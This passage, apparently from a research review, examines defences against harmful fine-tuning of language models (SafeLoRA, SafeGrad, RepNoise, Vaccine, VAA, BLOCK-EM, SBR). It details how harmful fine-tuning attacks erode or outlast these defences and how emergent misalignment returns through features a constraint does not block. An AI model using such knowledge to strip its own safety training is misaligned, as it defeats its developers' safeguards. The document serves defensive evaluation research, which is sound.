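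Two controls make it unlikely that just any frozen add-on would have the same effect. With a random add-on of the same size, the model turned out about the same as after plain fine-tuning. An add-on trained on an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted traits in some set-ups, but it suppressed the unwanted one significantly less than the proper add-on did. Riché and colleagues think the model may have tied what it learned to the unrelated add-on, much as it can with a placebo prompt.

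The clearest case of selective learning involved a cipher. The training answers were in French, but every word was encoded by shifting its letters, so the model never saw an ordinary French word. The aim was to teach the model to answer in French without teaching it to use the cipher. With the adapters, it learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher. Blocked learning can't explain this, since the model had to extract the French from encoded text. Inoculation prompting failed here, as its proposed mechanism predicts. The original model could not write the cipher on request, so no prompt could account for it in advance.

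### A repair that depended on answer length

Training data can also make a model look resistant to learning when no defence is present. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice until it became emergently misaligned, then on safe advice, and then on the risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to repair the model within 40 examples. It also appeared to prevent a relapse, because the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

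The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Rao and colleagues rewrote them to a similar length and repeated the experiment, and this time the second round of risky advice misaligned the model. According to their abstract, the rapid repair also largely disappeared, although the detailed results mainly show the loss of immunity.

Longer answers contain more tokens, so each safe example may have trained the model more than each risky one did. The model could also have learned to give long answers and to be safe when it did, much as a model can tie its behaviour to a prompt. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only one model. Anyone testing whether a small amount of safe data repairs a model can check for both by matching the safe and risky answers in length, as Rao and colleagues eventually did.

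## How do unequal settings favour a new defence?

Researchers usually tune their new defence for their own experiment but run competing defences with settings from other papers. They may also train the new defence on more safety data, give it more computation, or choose its checkpoint by a more favourable rule.

### One defence, three verdicts

SafeLoRA, which discards part of a finished LoRA update, shows how much the set-up matters. Three research groups applied it to the same chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, after training on GSM8K mathematics problems. Vishnubhotla and colleagues were studying how to evaluate defences. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, and Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, were testing new defences of their own. Each cell gives accuracy, then the harmful-response rate:

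| Source | Before task training | Plain fine-tuning | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 45.9%, harm 5.1% | 68.5%, harm 6.9% | 67.8%, harm 3.2% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 17.5%, harm 78.6% | 35.5%, harm 89.4% | 17.3%, harm 77.8% |
| Qi, Wang and colleagues | 82.4%, harm 24.0% | 86.0%, harm 29.0% | 83.4%, harm 26.5% |

SafeLoRA kept 97% of the accuracy gain in the first experiment, none in the second and about a quarter in the third, where the whole gain was only 18 problems out of 500. The harm figures can't be compared across rows, because the groups used different test requests and judges, and half of Entesari and Fazlyab's training data was harmful.

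The accuracy figures differ just as much, even before any training. The original chat model solved 18.5% of the problems in one experiment (17.5% after preliminary safety training), 45.9% in another and 82.4% in the third. Differences in prompts, length limits and rules for extracting the final answer probably explain most of this variation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in answer format may have led them to underestimate performance. Where accuracy starts low, some of the gain from fine-tuning probably comes from learning the expected format, so a defence could lower measured accuracy without making the model worse at mathematics.

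The amount of training also differed widely. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' full run on GSM8K took about 2,340 steps at a peak learning rate of 2e-4. Entesari and Fazlyab used 2,000 steps at 1e-5, and Qi, Wang and colleagues used 80 steps at 2.5e-6. The learning rate summed over all steps is about a thousand times higher in the first run than in the last. This ratio is only a rough guide to the difference in training, because the groups multiplied the LoRA weights by different constants, from 1/8 to 2.

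### One learning rate, inherited constants

Giving every method the same learning rate looks fair, but the right strength for a defence often depends on that rate. The defence that Entesari and Fazlyab propose is a good example. At each step, the training program computes a number $g$, which is positive when the model has become too much worse on a set of safety examples. It then allows only update directions $d$ that satisfy

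$$\nabla g^{\top} d \le -\kappa\, g$$

and picks the allowed direction closest to the ordinary gradient step. With plain gradient descent, a step of size $\eta$ leaves $g$ at no more than about $(1-\kappa\eta)\,g$. Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa = 1/\eta$, so each step tries to remove the whole violation at once. If they had lowered the learning rate tenfold and kept the old $\kappa$, each step would have had to remove only a tenth of it.

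They thus adapted their own defence to the learning rate. For the rival defences, they copied constants from the original papers wherever they could, including a penalty weight of 1 for AsFT and a disturbance of size 2 for Vaccine. Those papers had often used other models and training settings. They also ran plain fine-tuning at a single learning rate, although Kim and colleagues had cut its harm by more than two-thirds on another model just by tuning its training settings.

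Entesari and Fazlyab also tried nine combinations of their method's other constants on one model and task. Harm ranged only from 30.0% to 35.0%, and they kept a combination with 32.0% harm rather than the safest one. The search therefore gave their method little advantage, though a similar search might have helped the methods it was compared with more.

The constants they chose make the defence stricter than it sounds. It is meant to let up to 5% of safety examples get worse by more than a threshold of 0.1. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the rise in loss on safety example $i$, the program enforces

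$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + 10\,(\Delta\ell_i - 0.1),\; 0\big) \le 0.05$$

The 1 and the $10 \times 0.1$ cancel, which leaves $\max(10\,\Delta\ell_i, 0)$ inside the sum. The average rise in loss, with examples whose loss did not rise counted as zero, must therefore stay below 0.005, so the model can barely change its answers to the safety examples.

This may be why the model learned so little mathematics with the new defence. Qwen-3.5-4B solved 17.0% of GSM8K problems before task training, 63.3% after plain fine-tuning and 26.7% with the new defence, about a fifth of the gain from plain fine-tuning. The harmful-response rate was 36.0% with the new defence and 63.7% with plain fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that SafeLoRA and AsFT looked safe on this task only because they had failed to learn it. The same could be partly true of their own method. Measuring the harmful-response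 rate at a plain fine-tuning checkpoint that solves about 27% of the problems would help settle this.

A defence that blocked all learning would still score well on the other two tasks, because they leave almost nothing to learn. On the SST2 sentiment task, the same model was 94.0% accurate before any task training. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories into four topics, the original chat model already scored 100%.

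### Longer safety training

Before the task training, Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned every model on 5,000 answers labelled safe in the BeaverTails collection. The ordinary version of this stage lasted three epochs, or 1,500 steps. For Vaccine, Booster and Antibody, three defences that modify this stage, they followed the original recipes and trained for 20 epochs, or 10,000 steps.

Qwen-3.5-4B had a harmful-response rate of 20.4% after Antibody's safety stage and 35.0% after the ordinary safety stage. Entesari and Fazlyab note that they can't attribute the difference to Antibody's training objective, because the two stages also differed in length. Running the ordinary stage for 20 epochs would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of longer training.

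More safety training did not always help. After fine-tuning on SST2 data that was half harmful, Qwen-3.5-4B had a harmful-response rate of 68.8% with Vaccine, 66.5% with Booster and 54.6% with no defence. The two methods may backfire on this model, or their inherited constants may not suit it.

The ordinary safety stage also made two of the three models less safe. It lowered the harmful-response rate from 43.0% to 35.0% on Qwen-3.5-4B, but raised it from 43.4% to 54.6% on Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. The new defence then kept each model's rate close to where the safety stage had left it. On Llama, the rate was 79.4% after the GSM8K training, far above the original chat model's 55.3%. Skipping the safety stage is therefore itself a trivial baseline, but the main comparison omits it.

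### How many steps the user's task receives

The defence Lisa alternates between blocks of training on safety data and blocks on the user's data, with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards an earlier checkpoint. It can leave fewer steps for the user's task than plain fine-tuning does. Entesari and Fazlyab alternated 100 safety steps with 900 task steps.

Plain fine-tuning in their experiment took 2,000 steps (20 epochs on 1,000 examples at a batch size of 10). The paper doesn't specify whether Lisa's safety steps counted towards the same total. If they did, Lisa's run contained two blocks of each kind and only 1,800 task steps. If they were extra, Lisa received all 2,000 task steps and trained for about 10% longer overall. With equal blocks and a fixed total of 2,000 steps, Lisa would receive only 1,000 task steps.

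This uncertainty probably matters little. On GSM8K, Lisa reached 29.0% accuracy on Qwen-3.5-4B, compared with 63.3% for plain fine-tuning, and losing a tenth of the steps could hardly cause such a gap. On the other two models, Lisa was more accurate than plain fine-tuning (51.7% against 30.0% on Qwen-3.5-9B, and 42.7% against 35.5% on Llama) and slightly less harmful, so learning less can't explain its safety gain there.

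### Choosing the checkpoint

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained many versions of each model, so their results depend on which checkpoint they picked. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 chat models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion) on five harmless datasets. A program can check the answers in four of these: GSM8K, ARC (multiple-choice questions), Science10k (science questions answered with written reasoning) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The fifth was Alpaca.

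For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, combining a rank of 16 or 64 with adapters on either two attention matrices per layer or all the linear layers. They trained for five epochs and tested every epoch, giving 20 checkpoints per method. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers to 1,840 harmful requests.

For plain LoRA, they reported the most accurate checkpoint. For SafeLoRA, they reported both the most accurate checkpoint and the least harmful one:

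| Model and task | Plain LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, GSM8K | 35.8%, harm 11.2% | 32.7%, harm 7.2% | 31.1%, harm 5.7% |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 68.5%, harm 6.9% | 67.8%, harm 3.2% | 49.7%, harm 2.5% |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 72.8%, harm 8.5% | 79.1%, harm 6.9% | 78.1%, harm 6.6% |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 76.8%, harm 7.0% | 81.6%, harm 5.9% | 71.0%, harm 5.1% |
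| Llama-1B, Science10k | 55.4%, harm 10.8% | 47.4%, harm 8.3% | 46.3%, harm 6.0% |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 74.1%, harm 3.6% | 69.9%, harm 6.7% | 67.7%, harm 3.3% |
| Qwen-4B, Science10k | 75.3%, harm 14.2% | 76.8%, harm 8.3% | 76.8%, harm 8.3% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 77.7%, harm 5.7% | 75.9%, harm 9.7% | 67.8%, harm 6.6% |

The two "most accurate" columns use the same rule, so they can be compared fairly. Across all four checkable tasks, SafeLoRA was less harmful than plain LoRA in 11 of 16 cases. In the other five, including both 8B models on Science10k, it was more harmful and less accurate.

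When the researchers chose SafeLoRA's checkpoint for safety instead, it was less harmful in 15 of 16 cases. Part of that improvement comes from the selection rule. Plain LoRA also had 20 checkpoints, and the least harmful of them would probably look safer than the most accurate one. Even if all 20 had a true harmful-response rate of 7%, the lowest measured rate would be about 5.9% by chance, assuming independent errors.

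SafeLoRA's clearest success is with Llama-8B on GSM8K. With the same selection rule, it more than halved the harm, a difference of about five standard errors. The model answered nine fewer of the 1,319 questions correctly, a drop well within sampling error.

A lower learning rate might have achieved something similar, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues kept the rate fixed at a value recommended in a software library's documentation. Discarding part of Qwen-8B's update raised its GSM8K accuracy by almost five points, or three standard errors, which suggests that the update was too large and the learning rate too high. A lower rate could have made plain LoRA more accurate and perhaps safer.

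The length of training also affects the comparison. In these experiments, harm generally rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell, so a comparison after one epoch would have measured the plain model near its most harmful. By the fifth epoch, both 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen-4B, which had started at 27.0%, was safer. Only Llama-1B became more harmful on average. Accuracy was usually highest in the last epoch, so choosing the plain model by accuracy tended to select a late checkpoint, after the model had recovered much of its safety.

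Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers. Their set-up also limits comparisons between models, because they sometimes cut the batch size from 16 to 8 or 4 when memory ran short. At a fixed number of epochs, these smaller batches mean two to four times as many training steps. This matters less for SafeLoRA, which edits the weights from a finished plain LoRA run and so shares that run's batch size.

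### When the judge misreads an answer

SafeLoRA's largest apparent success in these experiments is mostly a measurement error. After training on ARC, Qwen-4B had a harmful-response rate of 48.7% with plain LoRA and 5.8% with SafeLoRA, while accuracy differed by one point. But Llama Guard often misclassified the plain LoRA model's single-character answers as harmful.

The same thing happened with other models. After training on BoolQ, Llama-8B answered "FALSE" when a user asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard classified the answer as unsafe. SafeLoRA helped models keep writing coherent sentences on such tasks, which is a different benefit from preventing harmful answers.

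To detect the problem, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured each answer's perplexity, which is how poorly a separate language model, GPT-2, predicts the text. Llama Guard marked a larger share of answers as harmful as perplexity rose.

Test results can also conflict when the model's answers are coherent. Llama Guard detected less harm from Llama-1B after five epochs of training on Alpaca than after one, but a second judge, which checks whether the model complied with the request, detected more compliance. Results also depended on the choice of test requests. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B was much safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench requests but less safe on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. Researchers who tried several tests and reported only the most favourable could make a weak defence look effective.

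### More safety data and more computation

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, developed a defence that, like A-GEM, removes the part of the user gradient that conflicts with safety. Unlike A-GEM, SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient itself:

$$g_{\text{final}} = g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $g'_{\text{user}}$ is the corrected user gradient, and $\rho$ is 1 by default. The safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model's output probabilities on harmful requests, so it trains the model to keep giving the original model's answers. A version that needs less computation trains on fixed refusals instead.

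The table shows results for Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, trained on SST2 data with 20% harmful examples. It lists graphics memory use in GB-hours, where one GB-hour is one gigabyte used for one hour.

| Method | Harmful-response rate | Task accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.1% | 94.4% | 7.32 |
| Safety examples mixed in (SafeInstr) | 32.7% | 93.8% | Not given |
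| Lisa | 43.3% | 93.9% | 18.31 |
| SafeGrad with fixed refusals | 11.7% | 93.7% | 14.43 |
| SafeGrad with KL loss | 4.4% | 93.5% | 27.71 |

SafeGrad is by far the safest, but it takes 3.8 times as much compute as plain fine-tuning. Every method that needed safety data received the same 100 examples, but some may have trained on them more often than others. SafeInstr mixes them into 1,000 user examples, so over ten epochs the model sees each one ten times. SafeGrad draws a batch of safety examples at every one of its 1,000 steps. If that batch contains ten examples, like the user batch, the model sees each one about 100 times.

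The simple mixture could use the same number of GB-hours. If GB-hours grow in proportion to the number of examples processed, 27.71 would be enough for about 2,800 safety examples per epoch, instead of 100, alongside the 1,000 user examples. Showing the same 100 examples ten times per epoch would take roughly 14.6 GB-hours, almost the same as the version of SafeGrad that uses less. That run would be an especially useful control, because SafeGrad without the correction adds the two gradients, much as training on an equal mixture does.

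Two results suggest that the stronger mixture would do well. Alssum and colleagues found that mixing in safety examples protected a model better than A-GEM did when 10% of the data was harmful. SafeGrad's correction is also small. With 25% harmful data, the cosine between the user and safety gradients was −0.05, so the correction removes a component only 5% as long as the user gradient. If the two gradients are about equally long, the safety gradient that SafeGrad adds is about 20 times as long as the part it removes. The ablations in the main paper vary the number of safety examples, the safety loss and $\rho$, but always keep the correction.

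The choice of safety loss seems to matter when safety examples are scarce. With ten examples, SafeGrad's harmful-response rate was 4.6% using the KL loss and 31.5% using fixed refusals. A simple mixture could also use the KL loss, and comparing it with SafeGrad would show how much the gradient correction adds.

SafeGrad did less well when rivals tested it. When 25% of the SST2 fine-tuning data was harmful, plain fine-tuning led to similar harm in both papers, 53.8% in the SafeGrad paper by Yi and colleagues and 51.6% in Entesari and Fazlyab's. SafeGrad reduced this to 4.2% in the first paper and 41.5% in the second. Both groups used the same learning rate and batch size, but Entesari and Fazlyab used a different model and judge and trained for twice as many epochs. Their model's harm was already 35.0% before the task training, so SafeGrad still prevented about three-fifths of the increase.

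These methods often need extra computation. In Entesari and Fazlyab's measurements, a training step took 2.4 times as long with SafeGrad as with plain fine-tuning, 3.7 times as long with AsFT and twice as long with their own defence. Lisa added no time per step in those measurements, but in the SafeGrad paper its whole run needed 2.5 times as much computation as plain fine-tuning. The overhead evidently depends on the implementation, so copying a figure from another paper is as risky as copying a penalty weight.

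### Effects that survived a matched control

The ASCENT paper checked whether the defence's advantage came from extra safety training. Before the first task step and then every 16 steps, ASCENT has the model answer 50 harmful requests, and Llama Guard scores the answers. ASCENT estimates how each weight matrix should change to raise the score, keeps the 32 strongest directions of that change and moves the weights a fixed distance along them. In the task steps between, it shrinks the parts of each update that oppose those directions.

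Less training can't explain the results, because the attack success rate ended below the original model's in all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 24.0% to 9.5% after training on GSM8K, while a model that had learned nothing would have stayed at 24.0%. The defence's safety training is a more plausible explanation, since the four rival defences only try to preserve existing safety.

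Qi, Wang and colleagues therefore built two controls with the same harmful requests, judge, schedule, size of safety update and number of task steps. One control applied the full safety gradient instead of its 32 strongest directions. The other used ASCENT's safety updates but left the task steps unchanged. The table shows the average change from plain fine-tuning over two models and four tasks, in points:

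| Method | Task score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety gradient | −12.7 | −15.5 |
| ASCENT's safety updates, ordinary task steps | −6.6 | −13.6 |
| ASCENT | +0.9 | −24.4 |

Repeated safety training alone achieved more than half of the reduction in harm, but it considerably reduced task performance. ASCENT was safer and better at the task in all eight cases. Its advantage therefore depends on how the task steps are treated.

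The size of that advantage is surprising given how gentle the treatment is. If $c$ is the part of a task update along one of the 32 directions, and $c$ is negative because it would reduce safety, ASCENT replaces it with

$$\frac{c}{1 + w^2}$$

The squared weights $w^2$ sum to 1 over the 32 directions. No part can shrink by more than half, and if the weights are equal, each shrinks by only 3%. ASCENT doesn't change the rest of the task update. It isn't obvious why this should raise the average task score by 7.5 points compared with ordinary task steps, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

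The controls also had to use the size of safety update that suited ASCENT. This isolates the mechanism well, but a provider using one of the simpler methods could choose a smaller update that harmed task performance less. Mixing ordinary refusals into the training data would be another simple alternative. It is also unclear whether ASCENT makes models refuse too much, because the researchers left out the 100 harmless requests in their main safety test.

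A matched control can also test whether a defence causes a side effect. Meng, Cong and colleagues (*One Risk Down, Another Up*, 2025) measured how defences against one risk change a model's other risks. They examined 32 defended models and found a statistically significant change in 77.1% of 166 comparisons, usually for the worse. But any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, so the defences' own mechanisms may not have caused these changes.

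For four of the increases, they fine-tuned the original model on GSM8K with the same learning rate, number of steps and batch size as the defence. The figures are changes relative to the original model's risk score:

| Model and defence | Other risk | With the defence | Matched GSM8K training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO (removes private information) | Complying with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
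| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias (reduces social bias) | Poor judgement about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Poor judgement about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Task Vector (reduces social bias) | Complying with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In two cases the matched harmless training reduced the risk, and in the other two it reproduced 28% and 35% of the increase. Generic fine-tuning therefore explains some of the side effects, but not most of them. Llama-3.2-1B failed to refuse 37.1% of harmful requests before further training, 50.2% after NPO, and about 35% after the matched harmless training.

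Meng and colleagues chose these four cases from more than 80 significant increases, so other side effects might be easier to reproduce. They also matched the number and nominal size of the training steps but not how far the weights moved. NPO trains a model to stop producing certain text, which could change the weights more than the same number of steps on mathematics would. A control that moved the weights equally far, or one that used several harmless datasets, would be a stricter test.

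## Do defences prevent the loss of safety or only delay it?

Most defences that a provider builds into a model before fine-tuning seem only to delay the loss of safety. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) trained six defended versions of Llama-3.1 on harmful data. At the highest learning rate, all six ended almost exactly as harmful as the undefended model. Two defences that stay active during fine-tuning have lasted longer in their developers' own tests, but they require the provider to control the training.

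### When the undefended model stays safe too

A defence can look good because it makes the model learn less, or because the attack used to test it is weak. If the harmful fine-tuning is too short or too mild, even an undefended model stays safe, so the test can't show that a defence is useless.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, met this problem while developing RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful text resemble random noise. An attack from earlier work moved the undefended Llama-2-7b-chat only from 0.04 to 0.06 on their harmfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 1. They therefore built stronger attacks and tried eight learning rates:

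| Learning rate | Undefended model | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Second lowest | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Five in the middle | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| Highest | 0.00 (garbled text) | 0.00 (garbled text) |

At the two lowest rates, RepNoise shows no clear benefit over no defence. It shows a benefit only at the five middle rates. At two of those, however, the RepNoise model scored zero because it had lost its fluency, not because it was safe.

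Testing a defence only on harmless training data can also hide how little it does. *Antibody* reports that when Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on clean mathematics problems, the harmful-response rate was 2.1% with plain fine-tuning and 1.3% with Vaccine, which looks like a reduction of more than a third. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the rates were 23.9% and 23.6%, so Vaccine made almost no difference in this set-up.

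### A shift to the right or a lower plateau

Plotting harm against the amount of harmful training, for both the undefended and the defended model, shows whether a defence prevents harm or only delays it. If it only delays harm, the defended model's curve rises later but eventually reaches the same height as the undefended model's, whereas if it prevents some of the harm, the curve levels off lower.

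A simplified case shows how the two shapes can arise. Let $x$ measure how far a model is from giving harmful answers, and suppose that harmful fine-tuning minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$. In very small steps at learning rate $\eta$, this gives

$$x(t) = x_0\, e^{-\eta t}$$

A defence applied before fine-tuning changes the starting distance $x_0$. If it triples $x_0$, the model reaches every level of harm $\ln 3/\eta$ later, which shifts the harm curve to the right. A lower learning rate stretches the curve instead. In both cases, harm reaches the same final level as it would with neither change.

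A penalty that stays in force during the training can change where the model ends up. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(x-x_0)^2$ to the loss makes training settle at

$$x_\infty = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,x_0$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model keeps half its original distance from harmful answers no matter how long training lasts. But real networks have many internal routes to the same behaviour, and a penalty may block only some of them.

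An experiment can show whether the gap between the defended and undefended models closes as training continues, though no finite experiment can prove that the loss of safety has stopped for good. In the main comparison by Rosati and colleagues, Vaccine scored 0.28 after a small attack at the lowest learning rate, against 0.47 for the undefended model. With ten times as much data, the scores were 0.73 and 0.74, so Vaccine clearly delayed the loss of safety but did not prevent it.

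RepNoise looked much more durable, with a score of 0.08 after the small attack and 0.12 after the large one. But its developers also found stronger and longer attacks that defeated it, one of which raised the score to 0.74. How much training it withstood depended on the random seed, since it lasted longer than the default with one alternative seed and failed sooner with another. It also failed when the harmful examples came from a different dataset than the one used to build the defence, so an evaluation has to vary the source of the examples as well as the amount of training.

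### How long is the delay?

For Booster, it can be short. Booster simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and penalises the progress that step makes. *Antibody* gives its results for several dataset sizes, always with a fifth of the examples harmful and the same number of epochs:

| Fine-tuning examples | Harmful-response rate with Booster | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6% | 13.3% |
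| 1,000 | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| 1,500 | 31.8% | 18.3% |
| 2,500 | 44.5% | 19.9% |

Plain fine-tuning reached a harm level of 23.9% with 1,000 examples, and in a test at that size Booster appears to remove more than half of the harm. With 1,500 examples, however, Booster had passed 23.9%, so reaching that level took less than 50% more data with Booster than without it. Training on the larger sets involves more distinct harmful examples as well as more steps, and the table can't separate the two effects.

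The table also shows that the model was still getting better at mathematics, so a provider can't always avoid the problem by training less. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) made this argument earlier in *Antidote*. They raised the learning rate and the number of epochs for four defences (Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa and LDIFS, which limits changes in internal representations), and the models tended to become more harmful under all four. Lower settings kept the models safer but reduced their accuracy on the user's task.

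Antidote waits until fine-tuning is over, then sets to zero the weights that contribute most when the model processes harmful text. Making the repair afterwards was meant to keep it from depending on how the training went. Averaged over several shares of harmful data in the fine-tuning set, the harmful-response rate was 60.9% with Antidote, compared with 73.5% for plain fine-tuning, 72.3% for RepNoise and 73.7% for Vaccine. Antidote therefore helped more than RepNoise and Vaccine, which are applied before fine-tuning, but most of the harmful responses remained. When the fine-tuning data was clean, Antidote didn't help (52.9% against 52.3% for plain fine-tuning).

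### Seventy-two longer runs

Zloczower and colleagues tested duration more systematically. They applied six defences separately to each of four open chat models, then fine-tuned every defended model on harmful examples alone, at three learning rates, for three passes through the data. This gave 72 defended runs, each measured at 21 checkpoints. A StrongREJECT judge scored answers to 1,000 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1 by how useful they were to the person asking. They measured capability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

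Every defended model ended more harmful than it began, by 0.372 on average. A defence that permanently halved the harm could also allow such a rise, so the rise alone doesn't show that defences only delay the loss of safety. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, however, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. With 1,000 requests, the standard error of such a difference could be as large as 0.02, so the results show no lasting benefit.

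The other results that the paper gives in figures, all at the highest learning rate, are less uniform:

| Model and defence | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | Peak 0.363, end 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

CTRAP is meant to make a model useless if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. After such an attack, Zephyr with CTRAP had lost some capability, but it still answered half the questions correctly and had become very harmful. Vaccine did worse in one respect on Llama-2, where the attack made the model more capable as well as more harmful.

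Some of these defences may not even delay the loss of safety. In most of the defended runs, harm rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

Any curve would tend to flatten at the end, because the learning rate fell smoothly towards zero and the third pass contributed only about 7% of the summed learning rate. This hardly affects the Llama-3.1 result, where the defended models had already caught up. It matters for a defence that still looks safe at the end, which Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge might fail under a longer attack.

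Each run used one random seed, and the researchers built the defended models themselves, in one case by adapting a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge. Better-tuned versions might last longer. But the attack was a standard one, not tailored to any defence's weak points. According to Zloczower and colleagues, a 2025 study led by Xiangyu Qi had already overturned favourable results for RepNoise and TAR by changing details such as the seed, the schedule or the data.

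In research on image classifiers, a 2019 guide by Nicholas Carlini and others recommends checking that doubling an attack's iterations does not raise its success rate. Few of the fine-tuning results above would pass that check.

### Does VAA resist harm or resist learning?

The one clear exception is vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) on Zephyr. During safety training, VAA emphasises the examples that a model forgets most easily and trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights. The defended Zephyr never scored above 0.069 for harmfulness at any of the three learning rates.

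The defended model also started with a capability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Guessing would score about 0.25 on three of the four tests, so the defence had removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing before the attack began. The StrongREJECT judge gives higher scores to useful answers, so a model that can no longer write a useful answer will score low even if it never refuses.

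The Qwen3 run makes this explanation more plausible. In that run, VAA's harmfulness peaked and then fell by a third, but its capability fell to 0.255, about what guessing would achieve. This suggests the model was failing rather than regaining its safety.

Fine-tuning the defended Zephyr on a harmless task would help show whether it resists harmful training in particular or learns more slowly in general. If the resistance is specific to harm, it should learn the task about as quickly as the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues call this ability to learn harmless tasks trainability, and made it one of their conditions for a successful defence. On five tasks that involve turning text into structured data, RepNoise models scored within 0.01 of undefended ones after training, so RepNoise did not work by blocking learning in general.

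A second control would be to attack an undefended Zephyr that had lost the same amount of capability for an unrelated reason. If that model also stayed below 0.069, VAA's safety training would explain little of the result.

### Obeying the constraint and becoming harmful anyway

BLOCK-EM remains active throughout fine-tuning, so under the simple model above we might expect it to produce a lower plateau. It worked very well for one epoch, but when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, emergent misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. In one case, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs, compared with about 40% after one epoch of plain fine-tuning. With a penalty a third as strong and a slightly different learning-rate schedule, 21% were misaligned after one epoch.

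The penalty stayed near zero for the whole run, which means it was still suppressing the 20 blocked features while misalignment returned through another mechanism.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for that route. Misalignment still returned when they froze all the layers after the blocked one, so changes to those layers were not essential. They then took a model that had become misaligned again and replaced its activations at the blocked layer with those of the original model for each token it generated. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The harmful signal must therefore already have been present at that layer, carried by features outside the blocked set. Blocking newly found features as well kept misalignment lower in the longer runs.

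*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with cruder constraints. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples while penalising distance from the safe model's weights. Between an early and a late checkpoint, the harmful-response rate rose from 8% to 73%, although the distance hardly changed (0.90 and 0.88). Learning a harmless sentiment task without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2, so a limit loose enough for ordinary tasks would also allow harmful ones. Penalising changes in internal representations failed in much the same way.

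### Two claims of durability

Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), the defence that Lu and colleagues propose, constrains the last point before the model chooses a word. For a few dangerous requests $x'$, it records the safe model's final hidden state $h_{\text{ref}}$, the list of numbers from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. During fine-tuning it minimises

$$L = L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x'} \lVert h_\theta(x') - h_{\text{ref}}(x')\rVert^2$$

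where $K$ is the number of requests. With 10% harmful data and 20 epochs, the average harmful-response rate over four tasks was 5.7%, compared with 70.7% for plain fine-tuning. A single recorded request worked almost as well as eight. Applied two layers earlier, the same constraint left a rate of 55.9%, which fits the idea that a model can work around a constraint if it has trainable layers left afterwards.

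Lu and colleagues then extended training to 50 epochs without changing anything else. The older defences passed 30% within ten epochs, and some failed by the fifth, while SBR stayed low throughout. This is a fair test of duration because the attack works under plain fine-tuning. But only 100 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, so over 50 epochs the model processed less than a fifth as many harmful examples as in the runs by Zloczower and colleagues.

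Average task scores were almost equal (78.2 with SBR and 78.1 without), which suggests that SBR doesn't block learning. The mathematics result is weaker evidence for this. The model scored 88.0% with another defence, which restricts changes to the opening tokens, and 82.8% with plain fine-tuning, so this training may have taught it little mathematics.

SBR's constraint also acts directly on the first word of the answer, because it fixes the hidden state at the end of the request. The model might refuse reliably and still have learned how to continue a harmful answer that someone else started. Lu and colleagues do not claim that SBR protects against jailbreaks at test time.

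*Antibody* combines safety training beforehand with a safeguard during fine-tuning. For each example, the training program compares how likely the model finds the user's answer $y$ and a standard refusal $y_r$, and turns the result into a weight:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

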